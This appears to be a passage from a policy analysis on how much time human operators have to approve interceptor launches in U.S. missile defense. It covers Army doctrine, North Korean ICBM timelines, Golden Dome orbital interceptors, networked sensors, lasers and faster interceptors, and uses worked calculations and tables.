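The U.S. Army's *Army Global Missile Defense Operations* (2023), a broader manual that also covers shorter-range systems such as Patriot, keeps the 2019 arrangement for human control. The crew asks permission after checking the criteria, and the release authority grants it for the current threat. Trained people must control the release of interceptors, and the stated purpose of the procedure is to prevent an "automated or unauthorized interceptor release".

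The 2023 text also directs regional commanders to give subordinates, before a threat appears, authority to execute within planned guidance and the rules of engagement. This is compatible with requiring permission for each threat because the manual keeps permission to engage central and makes only the conduct of the engagement local. Sending every adjustment back to headquarters would use up the time for deciding.

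The gap of 2009 is now narrower, at least in the written rules. The commander whose region is under attack normally leads the defense, and other commanders support. If missiles threaten both a foreign region and the United States, homeland defense has priority for any radar or ship that serves both. The manual requires commanders to agree on these relationships before they deploy the equipment, because they won't have time to negotiate during an attack. This arrangement still depends on knowing which region is under attack, and a missile's destination remains uncertain until its motors stop.

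### How many minutes a North Korean missile leaves

Hensley and colleagues write that the commander has "only a few minutes" to determine whether a launch threatens North America and engage it. The latest useful launch can test that:

latest launch = time of the last useful intercept − distance to the intercept point ÷ interceptor speed

This example uses a missile launched from Pyongyang on a minimum-energy trajectory and an interceptor from Fort Greely with an assumed average speed of 6 km/s. The system cannot hit a warhead that has re-entered the atmosphere. Re-entry lasts up to two minutes according to the 2019 manual, so the example puts the last useful intercept two minutes before impact. The missile's motors burn for up to five minutes, and the impact point is not firm until they stop.

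| | Los Angeles | Honolulu |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from Pyongyang | 9,560 km | 7,390 km |
| Missile's flight time | 31 min | 27 min |
| Last useful intercept, after launch | 29 min | 25 min |
| Distance from Fort Greely to that intercept | 3,200 km | 4,600 km |
| Interceptor's fly-out time | 9 min | 13 min |
| Latest useful launch | 20 min | 12 min |
| End of boost | 5 min | 5 min |
| Left for machines and people | 15 min | 7 min |

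Honolulu gets less than half as much time as Los Angeles because it is closer to North Korea and farther from the interceptors. If the interceptor averages only 5 km/s, the times in the last row fall to about 14 minutes for Los Angeles and 4 minutes for Honolulu. The real flight would last a little longer, but a depressed trajectory would leave less time.

Even if the crew's checks, the spoken relay and the two-person change took three minutes in total, the release authority would have about 12 minutes for Los Angeles and 4 for Honolulu. So "a few minutes" is about right for Hawaii and pessimistic for California, at least for a last shot. Hensley and colleagues were arguing that Northern Command needed its own warning staff, and a short estimate supports that argument.

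A commander who wants time for a second shot has to decide sooner. Against a missile aimed at Los Angeles, the crew would have to launch the first interceptor about 13 minutes into the missile's flight to see whether it hit and still fire again by the 20-minute mark. That leaves 8 minutes after boost to make the decision. Interceptors in Alaska could not do this for Honolulu, because the first would have to launch before the missile did, so the crew has to fire every interceptor it means to use in one salvo.

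The need for better data is a reason to wait. According to the 2023 manual, the forward radars near North Korea can't distinguish the warhead from debris for homeland defense because the warhead separates when it is out of their view. A missile bound for Los Angeles rises above the horizon of a radar in central Alaska about 9 minutes after launch. Waiting for that radar's data uses 4 of the 15 minutes, but it may save interceptors. A missile bound for Honolulu on this path never comes into that radar's view. In 2021 the chairman of the House subcommittee objected that the Pentagon's budget left out a radar for Hawaii.

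These minutes are enough for a person to make a fresh judgment about a familiar situation, and in the defense of Los Angeles they may be enough to judge an ambiguous one. Treating human approval as a formality is harder to justify here than in any other defense considered so far.

### Boost-phase defense has seconds

A defender who hits the missile during boost, while its motors still burn, avoids the decoys because the missile has not yet released them. But boost lasts three to five minutes, and the interceptor has to arrive before it ends.

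In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a national missile shield, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit. Because these interceptors would circle the Earth, most would be too far from any given missile launch to stop it. The number needed depends on how far each one can travel in the time left for an intercept.

Suppose a satellite detects the launch 30 s after ignition, the machines take the usual 8 s, and the interceptor averages 4 km/s. If the boost lasts B seconds and a person takes h seconds to decide, then

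reach = 4 km/s × (B − 38 − h)

The number of orbiting interceptors needed to keep one always within reach is roughly the area of the sphere at orbit height divided by the area of a circle whose radius is an interceptor's reach. For orbits 400 km up, this is 4 × (6,771 km ÷ reach)².

| Time for a human decision | Reach, 180 s boost | Interceptors in orbit | Reach, 300 s boost | Interceptors in orbit |
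|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 570 km | 570 | 1,050 km | 170 |
| 10 s | 530 km | 660 | 1,010 km | 180 |
| 30 s | 450 km | 910 | 930 km | 210 |
| 60 s | 330 km | 1,700 | 810 km | 280 |

These totals are for one interceptor against one missile, and ten missiles launched together from the same area would need ten times as many. The calculation ignores the time the interceptor takes to accelerate and the height difference between the satellite and the missile, and both omissions favour the defender. Orbits that avoid the poles would cut the numbers for North Korea. The ratios between the rows matter more than the totals.

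A constellation of fewer than about 1,400 interceptors has to fire within a minute of detecting a missile that burns for 180 s, and that minute has to cover both the human decision and the machine time. In the homeland system, the commander of Northern Command doesn't yet have a firm impact point after one minute but has time to wait for one.

The table also shows that the time for a human decision depends partly on money. Against the fast missile, allowing ten seconds, enough for a quick confirmation, requires about 16% more interceptors. Thirty seconds requires about 60% more, and a full minute triples the number. Against the slow missile, a minute requires about 70% more. Officials who say that boost-phase defense leaves no time for a human decision have usually assumed a particular number of satellites.

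### What a person could know in that time

An extra ten seconds helps only if the person deciding can learn something in that time. The existing engagement criteria depend on the predicted impact point, and there is no useful prediction during boost. As a missile accelerates from 4.9 to 7.2 km/s, its range grows from about 3,000 to 10,000 km. This happens late in the boost, so the predicted impact point moves thousands of kilometres while the interceptor is already in flight.

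An officer looking at the screen 45 s after ignition would see only what the satellites had already established, that a large rocket was rising from a certain place. The officer could not tell whether it was aimed at the United States or another country, or whether it was an attack at all. Hensley and colleagues point out that North Korea put a satellite into orbit in December 2012 with the Unha-3, a variant of one of its long-range missiles. A rule that let orbiting interceptors fire at every large rocket from North Korea would have allowed them to attack that satellite launch.

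Intelligence could distinguish a space launch from an attack, since a space launch uses a fixed pad and takes weeks of visible preparation. But the 2023 manual warns commanders that a space launch could be a disguised attack. Mobile launchers may give no such warning. Hensley and colleagues thought it conceivable that the first sign of a North Korean attack would be the infrared flash of the launch, in which case nobody would have raised the alert level beforehand.

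A late hit may also destroy the motor but not the warhead, which then flies on and comes down short of its target, possibly in a third country. Nobody can work out where it will land in the few seconds available.

The boost phase leaves less time to decide than midcourse, and a mistake there can do more harm. A mistaken midcourse launch mostly wastes an interceptor, whereas a mistaken boost-phase launch could destroy another country's satellite launch over or near that country's territory. A constellation of interceptors in orbit also passes over Russia and China, and an intercept there could look like the start of a war. These risks are a reason to keep the authority with the President, but the President is the person least likely to be available within a minute.

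### Authority over Golden Dome's interceptors

The 2019 sequence, which requires permission for each threat, can't simply carry over. Either the government buys enough satellites to leave a person some seconds to decide, or somebody gives permission in advance for a set period and launch area. Under the second option, the release authority would switch on a mode instead of approving a single engagement. A ship's commander does the same with the Phalanx gun, though the two modes could hit different targets.

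American officials have been clearer about the principle of human control than about the procedure. The Pentagon's 2026 assurance to Bloomberg about a human in the loop concerned targeting doctrine, and it left unclear whether a president's standing permission would count as human involvement. The White House memorandum of June 2026 sets a looser standard, because an operator with an off switch could meet its definition of control without looking at the missile.

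The Army's 2023 manual is stricter and requires human interaction in the engagement sequence to prevent an automated release. It covers interceptors based on land and at sea. If the military applied the same requirement to orbiting interceptors, a standing permission would probably violate it, so someone would have to rewrite the doctrine or pay for the extra satellites.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts the defense of ships and bases from a review by senior officials, but a shield over a whole country doesn't obviously fit that exemption. Without the exemption, an orbiting interceptor that selected its own targets would have to go through the review. That could force the Pentagon to state who decides on an intercept and when, although it would not have to publish the answer.

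Sharkey's objection to short veto windows is stronger for boost-phase defense, because the operator has no new information to base a veto on. Horowitz's case for deciding in advance is strongest during a few hours of acute crisis with one country, when the president knows the launch area and has good reason to think any large rocket from that country is a weapon.

That case weakens as the permission lasts longer and covers a wider area. To work against a surprise attack, a shield must stay switched on in quiet times, when a rocket is most likely to be carrying a satellite. The United States could restrict Golden Dome's automatic fire to declared crises and leave surprise attacks to the midcourse system, whose commander has minutes to decide. This would sacrifice some protection, but the President would have made a decision about a particular danger before the interceptors were free to fire.

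## Gaining time with airborne, networked and space sensors

Late detection reduces the officer's decision time more than any other weakness in the time budget, so a ship has the most to gain from a better-placed sensor, whether on an aircraft, on another ship, on a coast near the launch site or in orbit. The extra warning is easy to calculate, but how much of it is left for a human decision depends on what the ship can do about a missile its own radar can't yet see.

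### What height adds

The horizon formula also applies to radar on an aircraft. A radar at 8,000 m has a line of sight of 378 km to a missile at 5 m, made up of 369 km to the grazing point and 9 km beyond it. The subsonic sea-skimmer in Case A takes about 22 minutes to fly that distance, and the Mach 3 sea-skimmer in Case B takes about 6 minutes.

| Radar height | Possible carrier | Horizon for a 5 m missile | Warning in Case A | Warning in Case B |
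|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Reference ship | 27.6 km | 96 s | 27 s |
| 300 m | Helicopter | 81 km | 4.6 min | 79 s |
| 3,000 m | Medium-altitude drone | 235 km | 14 min | 3.8 min |
| 8,000 m | Early-warning aircraft | 378 km | 22 min | 6.2 min |
| 18,000 m | High-altitude drone | 562 km | 32 min | 9.2 min |

The formula slightly overestimates the horizon for high radars, as it does for high targets. If radar waves traveled in straight lines, the horizon from 8,000 m would be 327 km, which would still leave 19 minutes in Case A and just over 5 minutes in Case B.

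Radar power is a tighter limit than the horizon. The hypothetical radar in the National Research Council's 1998 study detects a missile with a radar cross-section of 0.01 m² at 94 km. An aircraft can see that far from about 420 m, so flying higher would not give earlier warning of that missile. The warning would be 325 s in Case A and 92 s in Case B, more than three times what the ship's own radar gives but far short of the table's 22 and 6 minutes. The aircraft's radar also has to pick out the missile against clutter from the sea below.

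The published estimates for hypersonic cruise missiles fit this pattern. ARTEMIS, the company that answered the US Navy's 2021 request, thought an airborne radar could detect such a missile 50 to 60 s before impact instead of 10 s. A missile that covers the reference ship's 27.6 km horizon in 10 s flies 138 to 166 km in 50 to 60 s. The horizon from 18,000 m is more than three times as far, so the company presumably expected a weak echo to set the limit. The Navy warned in its request that plasma, the hot ionised gas that surrounds a very fast missile, may hide the radar return.

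The Navy later paid another contractor about $800,000 to finish designing a radar mode for aircraft that would give ships early warning. The work ran from March 2023 to March 2025, according to Inknowvation's *SBIR-STTR Award*, and its stated targets were supersonic missiles, not hypersonic ones. Even a finished design would need more work before the radar mode could be used in flight.

The aircraft also has to be on station when the missile comes. If each flight gives four hours on station, a continuous watch takes six flights a day. The Houthis attacked American warships about once every two or three days, so a navy that flew only when it expected an attack would have missed some. Partly for this reason, the Navy named long-endurance drones in its request as the obvious choice to carry the sensors.

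### What the ship can do with someone else's data

The simplest help is an alert that a missile is coming from a certain direction. The ship can then classify the threat, clear the deck and get the officer's consent before the missile crosses the horizon. A track accurate enough to launch on is more useful, because the interceptor can leave early and meet the missile as it comes over the horizon. This is called launch on remote, because the track comes from a sensor that isn't the launcher's own.

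Here is what each one does in Case B, with the usual 5 s look between shots.

| What the ship receives | First launch | Intercepts | Useful shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 s after the missile crosses the horizon | 8.8 km | 1 |
| An alert | As the missile crosses the horizon | 12.5 and 3.4 km | 2 |
| A track it can launch on | 32 s before the missile crosses the horizon | 27.6, 10.2 and 2.3 km | 3 |

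The middle row is slightly optimistic, since the ship's radar still has to pick up the missile itself. But any alert that cuts the delay after the missile crosses the horizon from 8 s to less than 6.5 s gives the ship time for a second shot. In Case A, launching on another sensor's track raises the number of shots only from five to six.

A NATO paper estimates that a simple early-alert concept adds 15 to 90 s. Even the low end would double the officer's 15 s in Case B, without a new interceptor or a track good enough to fire on.

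Shooting at a missile that is still below the ship's horizon is harder. The ship's radar cannot reach the target there, so an interceptor must home on reflections from an aircraft's radar or carry its own radar transmitter, as the SM-6 does. In September 2016, at the White Sands range in New Mexico, an F-35B fighter detected a target beyond the horizon and passed its data to a land-based copy of an Aegis ship's launch system, which engaged the target with an SM-6. The test showed that the link could work, but it was a single engagement on a test range, and everyone involved expected the shot.

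### Why the track has to be fresh and accurate

A track that is a few seconds old may give the wrong position. A Mach 3 missile that starts an 8 g turn just after the last report is about 40 m off its predicted path after 1 s, about 1 km off after 5 s, and more than 5 km off after 12 s, the length of a Link 16 cycle. One report per cycle is enough for an alert but far too slow for guiding an interceptor, which needs several updates a second near the end of its flight.

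A direction error causes a larger position error at longer range. If an aircraft's estimate of its own heading is wrong by one milliradian, about a twentieth of a degree, it will locate a missile 200 km away about 200 m to one side of its true position. The interceptor's seeker then has to search a wider patch of sky.

Ships can also share radar data before any of them has a track. The Dutch and French navies have worked with the electronics company Thales on passing individual radar detections between ships, which they first demonstrated in a NATO exercise in 2021, according to Armada International's *The Blessed Plot* (2023). If two ships can both see a missile and their radars each turn once every 4 s, with the antennas pointing in opposite directions, together they get an echo every 2 s, so three echoes take 4 s instead of 8 s. A ship stationed 20 km towards the threat would also see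 a sea-skimmer 20 km earlier in its flight, which gains about 69 s in Case A and 20 s in Case B, but that ship would then be the nearer target.

### Forward radars and launches on shared tracks

A radar near the launch site gives earlier warning of ballistic missiles, as a higher radar does for sea-skimmers. If a missile is launched from 1,000 km away, the radar near the launch site could start tracking it within the first minute of flight. That would roughly double the 205 s of warning a ship gets from its own radar if it can see to 500 km.

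The United States had five such forward sites in May 2024, according to Senate testimony by the director of the Missile Defense Agency (Collins, 2024). He also said the agency's command network was sending sensor data to cue Aegis ships during the attacks on Red Sea shipping. A crew with outside cues is less likely to have detected the missiles only in their last seconds of flight, which supports the reading that the 9 to 20 s Commander Robertson described was his crew's response time.

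DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the test office's assessment for fiscal 2025, reports that the forward radars tracked Iranian and Houthi missiles during raids on Israel. This is the best combat evidence for shared sensors, though it comes without timings. The same assessment and Collins's testimony describe several cases of firing, or practising to fire, on another sensor's data:

| Date | Arrangement | Result |
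|---|---|---|
| From November 2023 | Patriot interceptors use the longer-range radar of a THAAD battery | Upgrade finished in Guam, with all batteries due by the end of 2025 |
| December 2024 | Aegis on Guam uses a separate land-based radar, the AN/TPY-6 | SM-3 intercepted a medium-range ballistic target |
| June 2025 | A new radar in Alaska passes its track through the command network to the homeland defense system | Tracked a target like an intercontinental missile, with a simulated intercept |

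Only the Guam test ended in a real hit, and it used a single ballistic target. DOT&E writes that flight tests have made limited use of realistic raid sizes, countermeasures and engagements involving several system elements at once. A shared track is most likely to go wrong under those conditions.

### Following gliders from orbit

Satellites offer the largest gain of all in Case D, the glider at 2.4 km/s. If they follow it from 1,000 km away, the officer has more than six minutes, compared with 168 s when the ship's radar detects it at 500 km and nothing when a small signature delays detection to 94 km. (Whether satellites can see the slower gliders at all is the unsettled question from the earlier dispute over their brightness.)

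A satellite helps even if the ship can't fire on its track. The ship can use the track to concentrate its radar's energy on one spot instead of searching. Detection range grows with the fourth root of that energy, so sixteen times the energy doubles the range. The ship would then find the glider at about 188 km instead of 94 km, and the officer would have about 38 s.

The Space Force wants stereo coverage because one satellite measures only the direction to a glider, and finding its position takes two satellites viewing it from different angles. Low-orbit tracking also depends on links that pass data from one satellite to the next. A satellite in low orbit moves over the ground at 6 to 7 km/s, so if it had to wait until it reached a ground station 3,000 km away, it would deliver its track nearly eight minutes late. The glider would fly more than 1,000 km in that time.

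The Missile Defense Agency has had two prototypes of the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor (HBTSS) in orbit since February 2024. Albon (2024) reports in *Missile Defense Agency satellites track first hypersonic launch* that the prototypes tracked their first hypersonic flight that June, during the first launch of the agency's hypersonic test vehicle. An HBTSS satellite observed the second such flight in January 2025.

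On 24 March 2025 the destroyer USS *Pinckney* detected and tracked a manoeuvring hypersonic target off Hawaii and fired a simulated SM-6 at it, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *MDA and Navy accomplish next step in Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2025). TWZ's *SM-6 Missile Closer To Proving Hypersonic Weapon Intercept Capability* reports that a satellite also took part, but DOT&E describes HBTSS's work that year as collecting data. The test is therefore good evidence that the ship can track such a target, but not that a ship can fire at one using a satellite's track. Collins said that two earlier satellites, since retired, had produced tracks good enough to engage ballistic missiles, and that the agency was preparing to show the same for gliders. A live SM-6 shot at a hypersonic target was still planned when DOT&E wrote.

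### The state of the American constellation

The Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, is building the operational version in batches it calls tranches. Tranche 1 will have 28 satellites to detect and track missiles and 126 to carry the data. By October 2026 the agency had made four of the ten Tranche 1 launches and had 84 satellites in orbit, according to ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites*. All 84 carry data. None of the tranche's tracking satellites had flown, and the trackers in low orbit were still prototypes and demonstrators.

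Defense Daily's *Second Tranche 1 Data Layer Satellite Launch Weeks Away* reports that the agency's director said in September he wanted the whole tranche in orbit within six to eight months, which would mean by spring 2027. ExecutiveGov's *SDA Issues RFI for Tracking Layer Tranche 4 Demos* lists 54 tracking satellites for Tranche 2, some with sensors accurate enough for fire control. Tranche 3 grew to 108 tracking satellites in July 2026, and the Space Force hopes to have them ready for launch by the end of 2029, according to *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*.

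Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), doubts the schedule for the tracking satellites. According to Breaking Defense's *SDA must be more realistic about real risks* (2026), the GAO's January report found the satellites at risk of falling short of both the Space Development Agency's own goals and the needs of their intended users.

The laser links are a particular worry. GAO found that the four contractors for the demonstration tranche had met the standards for laser terminals in only 4 of 32 cases, three of them by SpaceX, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Says SDA Meeting Minimum Viable Product, But GAO Notes Problems*. The Pentagon replied that the tranche had met its minimum standard. In March 2026 the agency was at least three months late in showing that its first operational satellites could communicate with each other by laser, according to Breaking Defense's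 *SDA hopes to bring satellite laser links into use* (2026).

The agency defends its method by saying that each tranche stands alone, so a delay in one doesn't hold up the next. GAO answers that the agency is therefore adding complexity to designs that haven't yet delivered their first capabilities. The method gets satellites into orbit sooner, but it may put up many of them before anyone knows whether the links work.

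Higher orbits are a partial hedge. Elodie Collins (2026) reports in *BAE Systems-Made Missile Tracking Satellites for Space Force Pass Preliminary Design Review* that the first medium-orbit trackers are expected to launch in late 2026, with a second group of ten arriving from fiscal 2029.

These infrared satellites do little for a ship facing a subsonic sea-skimmer. The Space Force is also building satellites to track moving aircraft. Its procurement command confirmed, without elaborating, that the first was launched in September 2026, according to Defense Daily's *SB-AMTI Gets $6 Billion Less in Senate Bill Than Envisioned by DAF*. If these satellites could track something as small as a cruise missile, a ship would no longer depend on a nearby aircraft, but there is no public evidence that they can.

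### Whether the seconds reach a person

If the ship can launch on an aircraft's track, an aircraft that detects the Case B missile at 94 km gives the ship 92 s before impact. An interceptor guided by the ship's own radar should launch no earlier than about 60 s before impact, so that it meets the missile at the horizon. After 8 s of machine time, the officer has about 25 s to think without delaying the launch. The ship also gets three shots instead of one. In Case A, the same detection gives the officer about three minutes.

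The officer gets that time because the horizon rules out an earlier intercept. An interceptor that finds its own target beyond the horizon removes that limit, and a commander can then use all the extra time to shoot sooner. If a Mach 3 missile were detected at 378 km and the interceptor could reach that far, firing as soon as the computers were ready would allow five shots. An officer who took up to 56 s to decide would still have all five, and one who took nearly four minutes would have four. Losing one shot in five is a small loss for a careful decision, and the missile's speed would not force a navy to give its officer less time.

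Procedures may determine the decision before any officer can make it. The first large tests of Golden Dome checked software and new "sensor-to-shooter linkages", Lieutenant General Brian Gibson told DefenseScoop in *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Engineers can make such a link faster by speeding up the data or by removing a human review step, and the total time doesn't show which they did.

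Longer tracks should help most with identification. An ambiguous track can take several minutes to identify, and an officer who can watch a low, slow object for ten minutes has time to see where it came from, whether it turns with the shipping lane and whether it answers a radio call.

But a higher radar also gives the crew many more airliners, helicopters and false echoes to sort out, because the area within a 378 km horizon is almost 190 times the area within 27.6 km. Extra minutes, which the crew of the *Gettysburg* probably had, don't help much if an aircraft is mislabeled on the screen.

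The more promising use of these sensors is to let an officer consent earlier. The officer could approve firing at a numbered track while the missile is still 60 km away, on condition that the ship's own radar then finds something at the predicted place, speed and height. This would give the officer half a minute to think without delaying the launch. The consent would have to lapse if the track dropped out and came back under a new number.

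### Mismatched tracks, broken links and borrowed identities

When two sensors track the same missile, their errors place it in slightly different positions, and a computer must determine whether the tracks belong to one object or two. It usually merges tracks that lie within a set distance of each other. If the two positions differ by 200 m, a limit of 100 m makes one missile appear as two, and the ship wastes interceptors on the false one. A limit of 1 km avoids that, but it merges two real missiles flying 500 m apart, so one of them gets no interceptor. It could also cause a friendly aircraft flying close to the missile's path to be labeled hostile. Better alignment between sensors reduces this tradeoff but doesn't eliminate it.

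A ship that relies on a remote track can also lose it. If an enemy jams the link as the Mach 3 missile nears the horizon, the officer is back to 15 s, probably after months of practice with much more. Crews therefore need to train without the link, though they tend to find this discouraging. A cyber-attack could also cut off the track, less visibly. DOT&E says the American system has a great many points of entry for attackers and that nobody has rigorously tested the whole system against them in realistic conditions. It also says the system can defend the United States against a small number of missiles when the full set of sensors supports the interceptors, so losing some sensors could weaken that defense.

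Networked defense also raises the question of who identified a track as hostile. An aircraft's crew may label the track, a coordinator on one ship may overrule them, and another ship may fire. Coordinators could already overrule a crew's label in the Red Sea. The 2023 Pentagon directive covers networked defense but doesn't settle whose judgment counts if the label is wrong. DOT&E lists the coordination of engagements among its top five challenges for the second year running. Recording the sensor, time and reason for each identification would at least let investigators trace a mistake afterwards.

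A stricter rule would require the firing ship to confirm the missile's speed and height on its own radar before every launch. That would put the responsibility on one crew. In Case B, the ship would also have to wait for the missile to cross the horizon, leaving time for two shots instead of three.

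## Gaining time with lasers and faster interceptors

Better sensors add time at the start of an engagement, and faster weapons add it at the end, where there is less to gain. The reference interceptor takes only 2.4 s to reach the 2 km keep-out range, so even a weapon that arrived instantly would give the officer at most 2.4 s more for a last shot against either sea-skimming missile. An instant weapon could add 35 s against the ballistic missile in Case C, which the ship has to stop 30 km away, and 24 s against the glider in Case D, which it has to stop 20 km away. A faster weapon adds more time when the crew wants several shots, because it saves fly-out time on each one.

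### How a laser changes the budget

In the budget, a laser's dwell time, τ, the seconds its beam must stay on one spot, replaces the fly-out time:

H = (D − K)/v − τ − M

The formula works only if the missile takes at least τ to fly from the laser's maximum reach, R, to the keep-out range, K, or (R − K)/v ≥ τ.

Suppose the laser reaches 5 km and needs 4 s to stop a missile. The subsonic missile in Case A takes 10.3 s to fly from 5 km to 2 km, which is enough for two attempts with about 2 s to re-aim. The Mach 3 missile in Case B covers the same distance in 2.9 s, which is too short for even one attempt. If the laser started firing at 5 km, it would finish when the missile was 0.9 km from the ship. The fastest missile this laser can stop before it reaches 2 km flies at about Mach 2.2.

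For a last shot in Case A, the laser leaves the officer 76 s and the interceptor leaves 78 s, so the laser gives slightly less time even though it has no fly-out time. This comparison slightly favors the interceptor, because a real one would start from rest and need about 3.7 s to fly out. The two weapons are roughly even at that range.

The laser helps more as an extra layer. Its operator can watch the heated spot through the aiming telescope and keep the beam on until the missile breaks up, so the crew doesn't need a separate 5 s look to check the result. The crew can also start the beam before it knows whether the last interceptor hit, since a wasted beam costs very little. In Case A, an officer who wants four chances to hit has to approve the first launch within 37 s if all four use interceptors. The officer can take 49 s if two interceptors meet the missile at 5 km or farther and two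 laser attempts follow. This comparison assumes that a laser attempt is as likely to succeed as an interceptor, which nobody has shown for missiles.

A laser can heat only one target at a time. If four subsonic missiles arrive together, the assumed laser can stop two at most. A drone flying at 200 km/h takes 54 s to cover the same 3 km, which is enough time for nine attempts with 2 s to re-aim between them.

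### Power, weather and the missile's skin

The 4 s is an assumption, but a rough calculation gives the same order of magnitude. Suppose a 60 kW laser puts half its power on a spot 10 cm wide, and the missile's skin absorbs half of that, or 15 kW. If the skin is 3 mm of aluminium, the spot contains about 64 g of metal. Melting it takes about 62 kJ, which the spot absorbs in about 4 s. This ignores the heat that the airflow carries away.

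The same thickness of steel would take about 15 s. Air friction at Mach 3 can heat a missile's nose to more than 500 °C, so its skin starts closer to failure, but designers also have to use materials that tolerate that heat. The beam may not have to melt through the skin, because a weakened skin can tear in the airflow and a damaged seeker can make the missile miss.

The next table counts attempts between the laser's reach and the keep-out range, with no time for re-aiming.

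| Laser and conditions | Dwell time | Attempts in Case A | Attempts in Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed laser, 5 km reach | 4 s | 2 | 0 |
| Twice the power | 2 s | 5 | 1 |
| Haze that halves the power on the target | 8 s | 1 | 0 |
| Steel skin instead of aluminium | 15 s | 0 | 0 |
| Reach of 10 km | 4 s | 6 | 1 |

A laser needs much more power to reach farther. The spot's width grows in proportion to distance, so at 10 km the same power is spread over four times the area it covers at 5 km. If the air also removes a tenth of the beam in each kilometre, the laser needs nearly seven times the power to keep the same dwell time, or about 400 kW instead of 60 kW. In poor weather, when the air might remove 30% per kilometre, the 60 kW laser's dwell time at 5 km would rise from 4 s to 14 s. 24 Kanal's *США впервые применили боевой лазер HELIOS против роя дронов* lists smoke, aerosols and sea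 humidity among the things that weaken a ship's laser.

The fixed dwell time is pessimistic in one respect, because the laser spot shrinks as the missile approaches and so heats it faster. If the dwell time is 4 s at 5 km and falls as the spot shrinks, the beam would destroy the Case B missile about 2.7 km from the ship. If the missile's nose can take twice as much heat, the beam would finish at 1.9 km, just inside the keep-out range. Whether this laser could stop a Mach 3 missile in time therefore depends on how much heat the nose can take.

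The laser is far too weak to stop ballistic missiles and gliders. To stop the Case C missile at 30 km with a 4 s dwell, it would have to start heating the missile at about 37 km. With the same optics, it would need about 55 times the power, or more than 3 MW, before counting any loss to the air. The missile's nose also has to withstand the heat of re-entry.

### What American lasers have destroyed

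The US Navy has one destroyer with a laser powerful enough to destroy aircraft, USS *Preble*, which has carried the 60 kW HELIOS since 2022. According to Digi24's *O arma laser experimentală a Marinei SUA a doborât patru drone*, Pentagon testers reported that it shot down at least one drone in 2024, and its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, says it destroyed four in a demonstration at sea in 2025. The public accounts don't give distances, speeds or how long the beam had to stay on target. Other destroyers carry a weaker laser called ODIN, which dazzles sensors.

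On land, the US military used a laser in the last week of August 2026 to shoot down three drones belonging to Mexican drug cartels in the Rio Grande Valley of Texas (Stone, 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*). Days later, the Army awarded AeroVironment a $464.8 million contract for laser weapons. The company called it the first American production contract for directed-energy weapons (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards AeroVironment nearly $500M contract for laser weapons*). Buying lasers in quantity suggests that the Army trusts them against drones, but it is not evidence that they can stop a missile.

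The American Airborne Laser, a chemical laser that flew in a converted Boeing 747, shot down two ballistic missiles, according to a history page from the Missile Defense Agency. Their motors were still burning, a stage when a missile's thin body is under heavy load and easier to break than a warhead. The Pentagon later ended the program.

The Navy wants lasers to stop missiles as well as drones. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, told Congress in May 2026 that directed energy was critical "particularly for ballistic missile and terminal defense". Keller (2026), in *The US Navy is full speed ahead on building a laser fleet*, explains that current ships can't supply the power. Even the newest destroyers need all their generators for their radar, as the Navy's surface warfare director said in 2019. Caudle's plan depends on a proposed battleship and other future warships. The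 Navy doesn't plan to buy the first battleship until 2028 and expects delivery in the 2030s, so for now a captain can't count on a laser to stop a sea-skimming missile.

### An interceptor that flies twice as fast

If the reference interceptor averaged 1.7 km/s instead of 0.85 km/s, it would reach a missile 10 km away in 5.9 s instead of 11.8 s. At 2 km, the faster interceptor would save only 1.2 s. The table shows how this changes the time left for a last shot.

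| Case | Fly-out at 0.85 km/s | Fly-out at 1.7 km/s | Human remainder before | Human remainder after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: subsonic sea-skimmer | 2.4 s | 1.2 s | 78 s | 79 s |
| B: Mach 3 sea-skimmer | 2.4 s | 1.2 s | 15 s | 16 s |
| C: ballistic missile | 35 s | 18 s | 126 s | 143 s |
| D: glider seen at 500 km | 24 s | 12 s | 168 s | 180 s |
| D: glider seen at 94 km | 24 s | 12 s | −1 s | 11 s |

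The faster interceptor helps most against the late-detected glider. It leaves a person 11 s, enough for a quick confirmation, while the slower one leaves no time.

Even these estimated savings are too high at short range. Suppose both interceptors accelerate at 30 g until they reach their top speeds of 0.85 and 1.7 km/s. The faster one then saves about 4.4 s at 10 km but only about 0.1 s at 2 km, because it is still accelerating at that point. For last shots against sea-skimming missiles, higher initial acceleration matters more than top speed.

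The faster interceptor makes more difference to the number of shots. With a 5 s look between shots and an instant decision, the ship gets seven shots instead of five in Case A and two instead of one in Case B. In Case A, the officer can take 42 s to decide, up from 13 s, and still have five shots. In Case B, the officer keeps the second shot only by approving the first within 6 s.

Case B shows how a faster weapon could put more pressure on the person deciding. The slower interceptor allows only one shot, and an officer who takes 10 s to decide still has it. With the faster interceptor, the same 10 s reduces the number of chances to shoot from two to one. The crew then needs a salvo of four interceptors for a 99% chance of a kill, compared with an average of 1.9 interceptors when it has two chances.

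### Reach, turning and the seeker

Doubling an interceptor's speed may also make it less likely to hit. Suppose its seeker, the sensor in its nose, first detects the Case B missile from 5 km away. The slower interceptor then has 2.7 s to correct its course, and at 30 g it can shift about 1 km sideways. The faster one has 1.8 s, can shift about half as far, and makes turns four times as wide at the same g.

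A faster interceptor does steer better with its fins in thin air. At 30 km, the glider's altitude in Case D, the air is about 1.5% as dense as at sea level, so fins need speed to produce useful force. Designers can also fit small thrusters that push the interceptor sideways.

Flying faster also heats the seeker. Near sea level, air brought to rest against the nose reaches about 375 °C at Mach 2.5 and well over 1,000 °C at Mach 5. A seeker window that hot can glow brightly enough to interfere with the infrared sensor behind it. A more severe form of this problem keeps interceptors built for space from working in the atmosphere.

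These losses could cancel the value of the extra shot in Case B. One shot with a kill probability of 0.7 stops the missile 70% of the time, and two independent shots with a kill probability of about 0.45 each also stop it about 70% of the time. A better seeker on the slower interceptor might therefore help as much as doubling its speed.

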